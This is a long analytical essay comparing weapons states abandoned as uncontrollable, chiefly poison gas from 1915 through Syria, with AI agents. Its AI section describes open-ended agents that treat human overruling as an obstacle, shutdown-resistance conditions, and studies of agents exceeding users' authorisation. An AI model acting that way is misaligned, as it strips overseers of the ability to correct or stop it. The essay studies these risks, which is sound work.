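# Weapons states gave up because they could not control them, and whether AI agents would be judged the same way

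## What it means to lose control of a weapon

When the United States gave up biological weapons, President Richard Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, justified the decision by their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Soldiers and officials have made similar complaints about poison gas, landmines and short-range nuclear weapons. Some governments then stopped using those weapons or took them out of service, while others kept them and used them anyway. A government that wants to drop a weapon of little use has good reason to call it uncontrollable, since that makes an easy decision look principled. The cases where states gave weapons up therefore do not by themselves show that armed forces will not tolerate a weapon they cannot control, or that they will treat artificial intelligence the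 same way. The question is how much the loss of control influenced those decisions, and whether it would have as much influence on decisions about AI systems that exceed their operators' limits.

### Control and five ways of losing it

Control here means the user's ability to limit where, when and on whom a weapon takes effect, and to stop it. Few weapons give their user all of that. Nobody can call back a rifle bullet, but this hardly matters because its flight lasts only a second or two. Lack of control becomes a problem when a weapon's effects continue long after the decision that caused them, or when nobody entitled to make that decision made it.

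A state can lose control of a weapon in five ways. The weapon's effects can drift, as when the wind blows a fixed quantity of gas back into the trenches of the army that released it. They can spread, as a contagious germ does when it multiplies in its victims and each victim infects others, so that the total harm no longer depends on how much the attacker released. They can persist, like a mine that still works years after the soldiers who laid it have gone home. A state can also lose custody, the secure possession of a weapon by the authority entitled to decide on its use, when a thief or a mutinous unit takes a working weapon. Finally, a weapon can go off or leak by accident.

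Each of these calls for a different remedy, so calling a weapon "uncontrollable" explains little. A weather forecast helps with drift but not with theft. A self-destruct timer on a mine is an engineered limit, a technical feature that bounds a weapon's effects, but it addresses only persistence. Control can also be lost in more than one way in the same incident. If a germ leaks from a factory, the accident may be over in minutes while the germ may only be starting to spread.

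Accidents can also destroy restraint that both sides want. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre give the example of city bombing in the Second World War. Germany and Britain at first bombed only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. This is a borderline case of accidental release, because the crews meant to drop their bombs but hit the wrong place, but it damaged restraint as much as a clear accident would have.

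An uncontrollable weapon is different from an unreliable one, which fails to work, as when a jammed fuse stops a shell from exploding. The distinction can blur, because if that shell explodes under a farmer ten years later, unreliability has turned into persistence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, draws a comparable distinction for AI, putting fabricated information and flawed code under reliability and treating loss of control as a separate risk. Uncontrollable also differs from indiscriminate, a category in the law of war for weapons that a user cannot aim at a military target or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. Drift, spread and persistence can all bring a weapon into that category, but theft does not, because a stolen shell is no less accurate.

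### Grades of abandonment

Abandonment is a state's decision to stop using, deploying or holding a weapon it has. It may be partial, and the state may reverse it. The mildest form is non-use, where the state keeps the weapon in storage. The United States did this with gas in the Pacific war. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* points out that gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and that the Americans had no reason to fear retaliation in kind. Withdrawal goes further, because the state takes the weapon away from the forces that would use it, as Germany did when it recalled its sawback bayonet during the First World War. Renunciation is abandonment that one state declares publicly without waiting for others, as the United States did with biological weapons. In a treaty ban, states bind one another to give up the weapon, often with a duty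 to destroy stocks and sometimes with inspections.

Lamberth and Scharre review the historical record and find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether it succeeds, so the record does not support ranking these grades by strength with the treaty at the top. They find that states hold back mostly because they fear an opponent will answer in kind. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained their deployment of anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs under a tacit understanding, whereas the belligerents of the First World War used gas despite an earlier treaty on gas projectiles. Simplicity does seem to help, since complete bans have held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others.

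The grades differ in how much they reveal about a state's motives. Non-use reveals little, because the state may never have had occasion to use the weapon. A treaty shows what a state would give up if its rivals promised the same, but not what it thinks of the weapon. Renunciation is more informative, because a state that gives up a weapon alone gets no promise in return. The political scientist James Morrow, whose study of 48 interstate wars Lamberth and Scharre cite, concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". When a state does renounce a weapon, its own opinion of the weapon must have strongly influenced the decision, unless it was seeking a good reputation.

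### A rule for comparing the cases

Comparing gas with mines, or either with software, requires some common measure. The rule that follows is this text's own simplification. A state keeps a weapon if the weapon's value beyond the best controllable substitute exceeds the expected harm to the state's own side plus the political and legal cost. A controllable substitute is another weapon that does most of the same job and stays within the user's limits. In symbols, the state keeps the weapon if

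V − S > H + P

where V is the value of the weapon, S the value of the best controllable substitute, H the expected harm to the state's own side (the probability of the harm times its size) and P the political and legal cost.

The closest published idea to this rule is the balance that Lamberth and Scharre describe between a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the capacity to destabilise relations between states. In their main example, nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet chemical weapons are the ones most states have given up. Lamberth and Scharre infer that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. The rule above differs from theirs by subtracting the value of the substitute, and by separating harm to one's own side, which would worry a general even if no outsider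 heard of it, from the consequences of other people's disapproval.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon is worth 10 units to an army. It has a one in ten chance of harming the army's own troops, and that harm would amount to 30 units, so the expected harm, H, is 3. Its political and legal drawbacks take away another 2. The best substitute is worth only 2 at first, but some years later engineers have improved it to 6.

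| | V | S | V − S | H + P | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitute | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 | Keep |
| Better substitute | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Abandon |

The weapon is equally uncontrollable in the first and second rows. The decision changed because the substitute improved. Even so, a minister who cites the danger to the army's own troops when announcing the decision is telling the truth, because without that danger the right-hand side would be 2 and the army would have kept the weapon. If the substitute had stayed poor, the chance of harm would have had to more than double, from one in ten to over one in five, before the army gave up the weapon.

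The rule is crude. It assumes that the state makes a single calculation, when an army, a treasury and a foreign ministry may each have their own figures. It also obscures how loss of control can affect V and P as well as H. Gas that blows away kills fewer of the enemy, which lowers V, and gas that reaches a village raises P. H also includes enemy retaliation, which is not evidence that a weapon is uncontrollable, since a perfectly controllable weapon would provoke it just as readily.

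### Rival explanations

In nearly every case, there are four competing explanations for why a state gave up a weapon. The state may have feared rebound, meaning harm to the side that used the weapon. The weapon may have had little military value, either because it never achieved much or because something else now does the job better, and talk of uncontrollability was an afterthought. Leaders may have held a moral taboo against the weapon and refused to use it even when it would have helped them. Or the state may have given it up to gain concessions from others or credit with the public.

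Price and Tannenwald make the best-known case for the taboo. They list wars, including Korea and the French war in Algeria, in which one side could have used gas without fear of retaliation in kind but did not. They also reject the view that gas was simply useless, because military establishments assessed it favourably on many occasions, even though wind and logistics made it awkward to use. They accept that the armies of the Second World War were badly prepared for gas warfare, but attribute this to legal and moral opposition between the wars, which had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

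If they are right, the rule above has a serious weakness, because its terms are not independent. Disapproval (P) can lead an army to invest less in a weapon, which reduces the weapon's value (V), so what an archive records as low utility may be an indirect effect of the taboo. Their argument against low utility is incomplete, however. A favourable assessment of gas shows that V was high, but it does not show that V − S was high, which is what a commander with plenty of high explosive would care about.

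Each explanation would leave different evidence in the record. If fear of rebound was decisive, officers should have complained about the danger to their own side in private papers before the public announcement, and the state should be willing to keep versions of the weapon that it can control. If low value was decisive, states should have kept weapons that were equally uncontrollable but had no substitute. If a taboo was decisive, states should have held back even where use would have been safe and effective. Public relations is the most likely motive where a state solemnly gives up a weapon it had already stopped relying on.

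### AI agents, bounded and open-ended

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction between steps. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of such systems, notes that no definition is widely accepted and instead uses a set of typical properties. One is underspecification, meaning that the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so. Agents differ in this respect from every weapon mentioned so far. The user of an agent deliberately leaves open how it will reach the goal, unlike a gunner, who settles a shell's path when he fires it.

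A bounded agent is one built to do a limited task, stay within its authorised scope and accept an order to stop. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) divides authorised scope into the role the agent may play, the objective it should pursue and the evidence it may rely on. It observes that each can fail separately, so an agent can use only permitted tools and still be working towards the wrong objective. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the philosopher Thornley's conditions for stopping: the agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise do its work competently. The paper drops the ban on causing a shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might rightly encourage people to switch it off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes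 similar demands in its ten principles for managing agents, which include interruptibility and "least privilege", the practice of giving an agent no more access than its task needs.

An open-ended agent has a broad goal, chooses its own means, and has no built-in point at which it has done enough. The lack of a stopping point matters for control because an agent that tries to get as much as possible of something always has more to gain, so a human's power to overrule it counts as an obstacle to its goal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent that stops optimising once it reaches a threshold may never take that obstacle into account, but this exception does not cover every agent that settles for enough.

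Whether an agent is bounded depends on more than the underlying model. *How are AI agents used* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured it, from the actions it can take, which depend on its tools. The same model can therefore run a bounded agent in one office and an open-ended agent in another. In the rule's terms, an armed force that distrusts the open-ended agent may have a controllable substitute readily available.

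An agent built to stay within its scope may still exceed it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real-world cases in which agents went beyond what their users had authorised, although neither user nor agent was malicious. The paper identifies 14 kinds of situation that trigger this behaviour, of which only two involve an attacker and the rest are pressures that arise in ordinary work. The result resembles a weapon drifting on the wind, in that the effects land where the user did not send them, but the cause is the agent's own choice of means. The parallel with losing custody of a weapon is more direct. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but the model leaked onto the internet forum 4chan, as Lamberth and Scharre recount. Developers cannot recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public.

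"Loss of control" has no settled meaning in this field, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold by describing it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The lower threshold is better for a comparison with weapons, because troops who release a gas cloud that blows back over them have lost control of it, even though it will soon disperse.

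## Poison gas on the Western Front and the turn against it between the wars

The order of events suggests that the difficulty of controlling poison gas was not why states gave it up. German and British soldiers breathed their own chlorine in 1915, but armies used far more gas after those accidents than before them. In the 1920s most of the great powers promised not to use gas, against the advice of the military experts they consulted. From 1939 to 1945 the main European armies fought each other without it.

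### How a cylinder attack worked

On 22 April 1915 German troops north of Ypres, in Belgium, opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French trenches. The historian Jones writes in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that the chemist Fritz Haber proposed the method because chlorine was easy to get and earlier attempts with tear-gas shells had failed. Soldiers carried the heavy cylinders into the front trench, hid them, and ran pipes from them over the parapet. The gas needed no explosive charge, because its own pressure drove it out when the cylinders were opened. Its spread then depended on the wind, which the crews wanted to be steady, from the right direction, and fresh but not gusty, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare.

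Wind direction decided which side breathed the gas, and wind speed decided how much harm it did. In a simplified model, each metre of front releases M kilograms of gas, which fills a layer of air h metres deep and moves off at u metres per second. A man in its path then receives a dose (concentration multiplied by time) of roughly

M / (u × h)

Doubling the wind speed halves the dose, and gusts dilute the gas further by stirring it upwards, which increases h. A very light wind gives a heavy dose but carries the gas away slowly. At two metres per second, a cloud crosses 200 metres of no man's land in 100 seconds. At half a metre per second, it takes almost seven minutes, and a shift in the wind during that time can send it back.

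Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so it runs downhill and collects in hollows and trenches. That made it attractive against men whom shells could not reach, but the gas also lasted longest in the places that the attacking infantry had to occupy.

At Ypres the Germans waited two weeks for a suitable wind that did not come, moved the cylinders from the south of the town to the north, and postponed the attack twice more. Shellfire hit some of the cylinders, and the escaping gas killed three German soldiers and injured 50. When the attack came, the German infantry advanced cautiously for fear of their own gas. They gained two and a half miles by nightfall but had too few troops at hand to go further. Reserves are hard to hold ready for weeks while waiting for the right wind. Dependence on the wind therefore lowered the military value of gas (V in the rule above) and endangered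 the men who released it.

German officers had foreseen some of this. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army on the Western Front, worried that the Allies would retaliate with gas and that the prevailing westerly wind would favour them. He objected to the risk of retaliation, which relates only indirectly to control.

### Loos and Hulluch

The British responded with their own gas attack at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915. General Sir Douglas Haig had too few guns and shells for an attack that his government had ordered over unsuitable ground, and a demonstration of chlorine persuaded him that gas could make up for the shortage. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the British gas companies, planned to release 150 tons of chlorine from 5,500 cylinders. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* gives 140 tons and 5,100 cylinders, but Foulkes's figures are the closest to official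 because he was responsible for the cylinders.

Haig ordered the release at Loos after taking a meteorologist's advice and watching the smoke drift from his aide's cigarette. The wind then seemed to change, but it was too late to cancel the order. Foulkes, who was in charge of the gas, noted in his diary that the air was almost calm and "very unfavourable for a gas attack", but that nobody could put off the battle. The loss of control was therefore not a complete surprise to him. On the right of the line, the cloud helped two divisions advance. Elsewhere, as the University of Glasgow's *The Fallen* describes, it blew back onto the attacking troops, hung over the ground they had to cross and lingered in the German trenches they had to hold.

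The National Army Museum puts the number of British gas casualties at around 2,600. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* gives 2,632, with seven deaths, and another published total is 2,639, which is probably the same count with the dead added. Some of these casualties came from accidental releases rather than gas carried by the wind, but the totals do not separate the two. In a report in The National Archives' *Gas attack*, an officer with the 12th Highland Light Infantry wrote that two or three cylinders had burst and several more had leaked, causing several casualties. He blamed these on carelessness because the men's gas helmets worked well. The distinction matters for the argument because better plumbing can prevent leaks, and the British soon fitted rubber connections.

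Britain's own gas caused only about one in twenty of its casualties at Loos, where the army lost over 50,000 men killed, wounded or missing. Jones adds that two-thirds of the gas cases were more terrified than badly hurt. It should have worried Haig more that nobody reported a single German killed by the gas.

The best-known case of German gas blowing back came seven months later near Hulluch, a village just north of Loos. At the end of April 1916 the Germans released gas there against an Irish division. The first cloud did heavy damage, but on 29 April the wind turned a second one back over the German trenches. German losses are uncertain. Jones records a German cloud that gassed 1,450 German soldiers and killed 138 of them, but he does not say where, and it may have been on the Eastern Front, where he says such accidents were worse.

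### Moving the release point to the enemy's side

Firing gas in artillery shells made it much less likely to drift back to the side that used it, because the shells released it in the enemy's trench. In February 1916 the French introduced shells containing phosgene, which is far more poisonous than chlorine, with a bursting charge just large enough to crack the case. The Germans followed in March with a similar shell. But each shell carried very little gas. The first lethal German gas shell held 0.285 litres, so gunners had to fire a great many to build up a concentration that would defeat a mask.

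William Livens, a British officer, found a crude way round this. His projector, a tube dug into the ground behind the front line, threw a drum holding 11 litres of liquefied gas about a mile. One drum held as much liquid as almost forty of those German shells. Crews fired hundreds or even thousands of projectors at once electrically, and the cloud often formed so fast that men breathed it before they could put on their masks. The Germans copied the device and used it against the Italians at Caporetto in October 1917.

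Shells did not simply replace cylinders, as the record of the three main armies on the Western Front shows.

| Army | Gas-cloud attacks, 1915–18 | Gas shells as a share of artillery ammunition by the Armistice |
|---|---|---|
| British | 150 | about 25% |
| German | 50 | about 50% |
| French | 20 | about 35% |

The Germans usually had the wind against them, so they came to rely on shells. The British had the wind behind them more often and were short of shells for much of the war. They launched three times as many cloud attacks as the Germans, even though they had gassed their own troops at Loos. Jones writes that after Loos the British almost never used gas directly to assist an assault. Instead, they released it to wear the Germans down in sectors away from the main attack, where no British infantry had to follow the cloud. In 1918 they also made ten attacks using a total of 27,000 cylinders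 loaded on railway wagons. For these, they pulled their own infantry out of the front line and opened the cylinders with electric detonators.

### Mustard gas and the attacker's own advance

Mustard gas raised a different problem of control. It is an oily liquid, and bursting shells scattered it in droplets that evaporated slowly, sometimes over days. It inflamed the eyes and lungs and blistered the skin through clothing. The Germans first fired it at Ypres on the night of 12 July 1917, using 50,000 shells and 125 tonnes of liquid. Of the 2,143 British soldiers who reached casualty clearing stations after the bombardment, 95 died, a low proportion. But the Germans reported that the British guns were nearly silent for two days.

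An army that fires mustard gas at a position cannot safely occupy it, so German planners chose their gases according to where their own men would go. In the offensives of spring 1918 they fired short-lived gases at the positions their infantry meant to take. They kept mustard for the flanks and rear, where it made up as much as 80 per cent of the shells, to block reinforcements and silence artillery. In April they drenched Armentières with mustard and sent their infantry round the town. When the Germans were retreating later that year, mustard's persistence suited them even better, because it hurt only the advancing side.

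Civilians could not plan in this way. The Germans shelled Armentières with mustard gas in July 1917 while people were still living there, causing 675 civilian casualties, 86 of them fatal.

Haber reportedly warned the German High Command to use mustard gas only if Germany was certain to win within a year. He thought the Allies would be making their own after that, and Germany would be unable to replace the uniforms contaminated by Allied gas. His forecast was accurate, but he was warning about retaliation, not about whether Germany could control the gas.

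Armies used more gas after 1915, which suggests that rebound did not weigh heavily with them. Gas rose from a negligible share of artillery ammunition in 1915 to between a fifth and a half by the end of the war, depending on the army. When the Red Cross called on the belligerents in February 1918 to give up gas, both sides refused. By that November the Americans alone could produce 1,600 tonnes of agent a month, and all the main belligerents had plans to use more in 1919. Rebound quickly changed how and where armies released gas. It did not make them stop, because shells, projectors and better planning had reduced the expected harm to their own side (H in the rule) to a level they could accept.

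### The treaties of the 1920s

After the war the pressure against gas came from politicians and the public. Zanders (2026) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that Britain asked the military advisers of the new League of Nations about gas in 1920. The officers answered that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other accepted methods if used only against combatants. Their president then conceded that gas harmed civilians as well as troops because it "could not be regulated and limited to any well defined area". Although he had admitted that the weapon was uncontrollable, the officers did not conclude that states should give it up, and instead recommended more research to prepare for an enemy who used it.

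A year later Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, drew the opposite conclusion from the same admission. He argued that if gas could not be confined to military targets, aircraft dropping gas bombs might destroy whole civilian populations. He was worried about those civilians rather than about gas blowing back on the army that released it. In the rule's terms, loss of control had moved from H to P, the political and legal cost.

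The first attempt at a ban came at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. Price and Tannenwald show that it owed little to military advice. A subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large bodies of non-combatants, but Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, pushed through a complete ban on first use. The other delegates accepted it partly because they thought it repeated older promises and would not stop anyone preparing for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald also trace much of the public's fear to the chemical industry and the gas-warfare departments, which had exaggerated the danger to win tariffs and save their budgets.

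Hughes paid attention to public opinion at home. Bunn explains in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* that Hughes had President Harding appoint an advisory committee of prominent citizens, and that Senator Elihu Root represented the United States at the conference. The Senate consented to the treaty without a dissenting vote, but it never came into force because France, whose ratification was required, objected to its rules on submarines.

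Governments tried again at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva, where they signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925. It repeated the Washington ban on the use of gas and, at Poland's suggestion, extended it to bacteriological warfare. This addition became important again when the United States reviewed its biological weapons in 1969. The preamble bases the ban on the condemnation of gas by "the general opinion of the civilized world" and does not mention that gas drifts, persists or endangers its user.

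The Protocol forbade use but not manufacture or storage, and Zanders stresses that it worked as a contract. The parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves", so if one of them used gas, its victim could reply with gas. The Protocol did not protect colonies, insurgents or states that had not joined it. Many governments made these limits explicit in reservations, which stated that they would observe the Protocol only towards other parties and only until an enemy or its allies broke it. In effect they had promised not to use gas first. The reservations are also evidence that these governments did not expect gas to harm mainly their own troops, since they would then have had little reason to insist on the right to reply with it.

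The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it between the wars. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported ratification, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied hard against it, and the Senate did not vote on it at the time. Some veterans also opposed it. The online exhibit *U.S. Ratification Failure* quotes the American Legion's claim that gas was "one of the most humane weapons of warfare" and the most effective in ending a war. Senator David Reed complained that the ban would force Americans to blow up or bayonet an enemy they could otherwise blind for an hour. Neither argument was about the danger of gas to the side that uses it. The United States ratified the Protocol in 1975, according to *Geneva Protocol*, a copy of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

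### Why the European armies did not use gas on each other

Britain and Germany both entered the Second World War with gas, trained troops and plans for using it. At the outbreak they exchanged pledges not to use gas first, and both kept their pledges throughout the war, even though both bombed cities.

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, reports that only enemy use would have triggered Allied use. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not reply in kind, which also fits this explanation. Price and Tannenwald object that retaliation with incendiary bombs was also terrible, yet fear of it did not prevent the bombing of cities, so deterrence alone does not explain why states treated gas as a special threshold.

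The political scientist Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, looks for the answer inside the armed forces. Gas works best by surprise, so two nervous enemies who both had it should have been quick to take any accident as an attack. Britain had taken the stray bombs on London in August 1940 that way. Several accidents with gas passed without escalation:

- In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army assumed, on little evidence, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
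- In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship in Bari harbour that was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. Gas drifted over the town. Legro puts the dead at some 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, many of them victims of the contaminated water and air. The Allies covered up the cause.
- At Anzio a German shell struck an Allied depot and released a cloud that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

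Legro's explanation is that neither army liked gas. British officers remembered the interference of civilian chemists, the privileges of the gas companies and how gas complicated the battlefield. The Royal Air Force wanted the room in its bombers for high explosive and incendiaries. The German army had built its doctrine around speed and encirclement, and gas slowed soldiers down and clogged supply lines. Gas also needed central control, but the German army left many decisions to junior commanders.

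Legro's evidence for these attitudes is good, but his evidence that they caused the restraint is weaker. He tests culture mainly against three theories that predict escalation, and he tests mutual deterrence, which predicts restraint, less thoroughly. A general who fears retaliation also has good reason to hush up an accident. One of Legro's findings is hard to explain by deterrence, though. In 1942 the British Army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because India was vulnerable to gas. By 1944 that danger had passed, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas. Legro (2000) gives deterrence more weight in a later piece, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* He accepts that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces, along with a shortage of raw materials, the lack of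 deliverable supplies of the newest agents, and the early success of conventional attacks.

Part of what Legro calls culture is a judgement about what works. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on a history blog, argues that gas does not work within modern tactical systems, and Jones thinks that armies avoided gas in 1939–45 because they had more effective methods. In the rule's terms, tanks, aircraft and high explosive had raised S, the value of the best controllable substitute. This explanation fits Germany in 1940 very well, but it fits badly by 1944, when the retreating German army could have used mustard gas to slow its pursuers, as it had in 1918. Deterrence better explains those last years, since Allied bombers could have retaliated by dropping gas on German cities.

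The remaining explanation is the taboo. Price and Tannenwald argue that it failed in Ethiopia because governments reserved it for wars among nations that regarded one another as civilised. Italy defended itself by claiming that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted as civilised, and Iraq's foreign minister drew a similar line between his region and Europe when he defended Iraqi gas attacks in 1988. This argument accounts for the exceptions, but it means the taboo depended as much on who the victim was as on the weapon.

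*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91 per cent supported using gas against Japan, with 67 per cent wanting it for retaliation and 24 per cent wanting to use it first. Most of the soldiers therefore held roughly the Geneva Protocol's position, even though the United States had not ratified it. However, enlisted men did not decide whether to use gas, and a norm against first use is hard to distinguish from a prudent wish not to start gas warfare.

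### How much weight is left for uncontrollability

Very little of this evidence concerns rebound. In Legro's account, weather mattered to the British mainly as a reason not to invest in gas, because its effect depended on local climate and geography and the interwar army did not know where it would next have to fight. None of the British and German officers whose reasoning he reports held back in 1939–45 because the gas might blow over their own men. Other archives may record that fear, but if it had been decisive, it ought to be easier to find.

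Loss of control did have indirect effects. Gas lingered on the ground and hindered armies that planned to advance quickly, so it was less useful to them. Cecil and others' best argument for a ban was that gas could not be kept away from civilians, and this argument helped to create the rule against first use that both sides later observed. Neither effect would have mattered much without the fear of retaliation and the availability of other weapons. As late as July 1944, British planners thought that gas might break the German line if the advance through France or Italy stalled. They would hardly have suggested this if they had believed that an army could not control it.

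## Chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria

Iraq and Syria kept using chemical weapons even though soldiers in both armies breathed their own side's gas, so dependence on the wind was not enough to keep these weapons out of use. Iraq used about 2,500 tons of chemical agents between 1983 and 1988, against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Syrian government forces carried out more than 300 chemical attacks between 2012 and 2018.

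### Iraq, 1983–1988

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, but by 1982 Iran had recovered almost all its territory and refused a ceasefire. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iraq once devasted Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024), Iraq began to use gas systematically once Iran had the momentum, aiming mustard gas at the mass infantry attacks that gave Iran its advantage. Iraq could not match Iran's numbers, so it had no obvious substitute for gas.

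Sources differ on when Iraq first used chemical weapons against Iranian troops. The Wilson Center's *Part II*, from a three-part series on Iraqi records, gives 1983. The Dupuy Institute's *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War (7)* (2018) lists four Iranian soldiers who died in October 1982, probably from mustard gas, and 318 Iranian casualties in mid-August 1983. The August entry fits the date that Military Wiki, a weak source, gives for a chemical attack at Haj Omran, in the mountains on Iraq's north-eastern border. According to an often-told story about that battle, the Iraqis fired mustard gas at Iranians on the heights, and it sank back down the slope onto Iraqi troops. This may well have happened, but the argument does not depend on it.

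According to the Wilson Center's *Part III*, scholars have noted many occasions when Iraq accidentally gassed its own troops, wind blew gas back over Iraqi positions, munitions leaked, or crews had mishaps while loading chemical bombs. Some of these scholars doubted Iraq's claims that Iran had used gas, and self-inflicted injuries gave them another explanation for Iraqi gas casualties. This gave them a motive to count doubtful incidents, but such incidents probably don't account for the whole pattern.

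Without a reliable total of Iraqis hurt in this way, the best guide to the expected harm to Iraq's own side (H in the rule) is what Iraq did next. It added nerve agents, which caused 40 of the 400 Iranian casualties in an attack on 17 March 1984. The Wilson Center's *Part I* describes how Iraq widened its targets from Iranian troops to border villages, Kurdish rebels and Kurdish civilians. Iraq first used gas as an emergency measure against Iranian attacks, but by 1988 it was building gas into its own offensives. It is unclear how far the accidents prompted these changes. Progress was also slow. In March 1985, for example, Iraq used gas five times against an Iranian offensive and caused only about 200 casualties, apparently none fatal.

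In April 1988 Iraq took about two days to retake the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years. Iraq used gas together with a very heavy conventional bombardment, so any figure for deaths from gas alone is a guess. Faw is a better test of the danger gas poses to the side using it than an air raid on a distant town, because Iraqi infantry had to advance over ground their own side had gassed. Nerve agents made this easier, since they linger less than mustard. Iraq had the advantage in men and guns, so a commander who feared his own gas above everything else would have attacked without it.

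A month earlier, on 16 March, Iraqi aircraft had gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken. Estimates of the dead usually range from about 3,200 to 5,000, nearly all civilians. American officials suggested at the time that Iran shared the blame, because some victims seemed to have died from a cyanide compound that the officials believed Iraq did not use. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* concludes that this allegation may have begun as conjecture. Iraq's own files support this conclusion. The only Iranian chemical attack alleged in them near Halabja at about that time consisted of twenty mustard shells, fired two weeks after the town was gassed.

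Other governments did little to make Iraq stop. Until 1984 it had no trouble buying what its programme needed. In a press release that February, Iraq warned the invaders that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide capable of annihilating it". On 30 March the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war, and the United States began to license exports of certain chemicals. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted soon afterwards that reports of Iraqi gas attacks had dwindled but not stopped. Iranian media had also stopped publicising the attacks, so part of the decline may have been in the reporting. Iran could not deter Iraq by threatening to retaliate with chemical weapons, because its own programme started late. The Trench explains that this programme cannot have been advanced by the time of the ceasefire in August 1988.

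### Syria, 2012–2018

*Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, is the fullest record of chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. Schneider and Lütkefend examined 498 reports and accepted 336 of them. They attribute about 98 per cent of those attacks to President Bashar al-Assad's government and the rest to the Islamic State group. At minimum, they required one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones, so the total includes some attacks that a court might not consider proven. By May 2020, GPPi had accepted 349 of 519 reports.

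The deadliest attack came on 21 August 2013, when government forces fired sarin, a nerve agent, into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400. President Barack Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, but he postponed air strikes. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's arsenal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states then destroyed.

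About nine in ten of the attacks that GPPi counted happened after that. Most involved chlorine, which Syria could still obtain because it has civilian uses such as water purification. Medical workers and rescuers attributed only 188 deaths directly to chlorine, but they treated more than 5,000 people it had injured. Schneider and Lütkefend suggest that the low death toll suited the government because it made headlines abroad less likely.

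Another sarin attack killed roughly 80 to 100 people on 4 April 2017 at Khan Shaykhun, in north-west Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, confirmed that sarin was used, and a joint investigation with the UN held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigators' mandate that November. In 2018 the OPCW's member states set up a new team to identify perpetrators. The team later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including the chlorine attack that killed at least 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018.

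A rebel commander told Schneider and Lütkefend that government forces around Damascus avoided firing chlorine at open positions close to their own, for fear that it would blow back into their trenches. They preferred to use it against tunnels and fortified trenches, though their own troops still regularly encountered chlorine underground. This is one man's account, from the opposing side, but it describes the same adjustment that the armies of 1915 made.

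Chemical attacks from the air were too inaccurate to support troops in close fighting, so loss of control did rule out that use of the weapon. During the rebel offensive in Idlib province in 2015, the government's front was collapsing and up to 150 of its fighters were trapped in a hospital for about a month. Yet its helicopters were dropping chlorine on towns well behind the rebel lines. Only three of the 58 chlorine attacks in that campaign hit areas the two sides were fighting over. One village, Kansafra, suffered four attacks in six weeks although the government had no prospect of capturing it.

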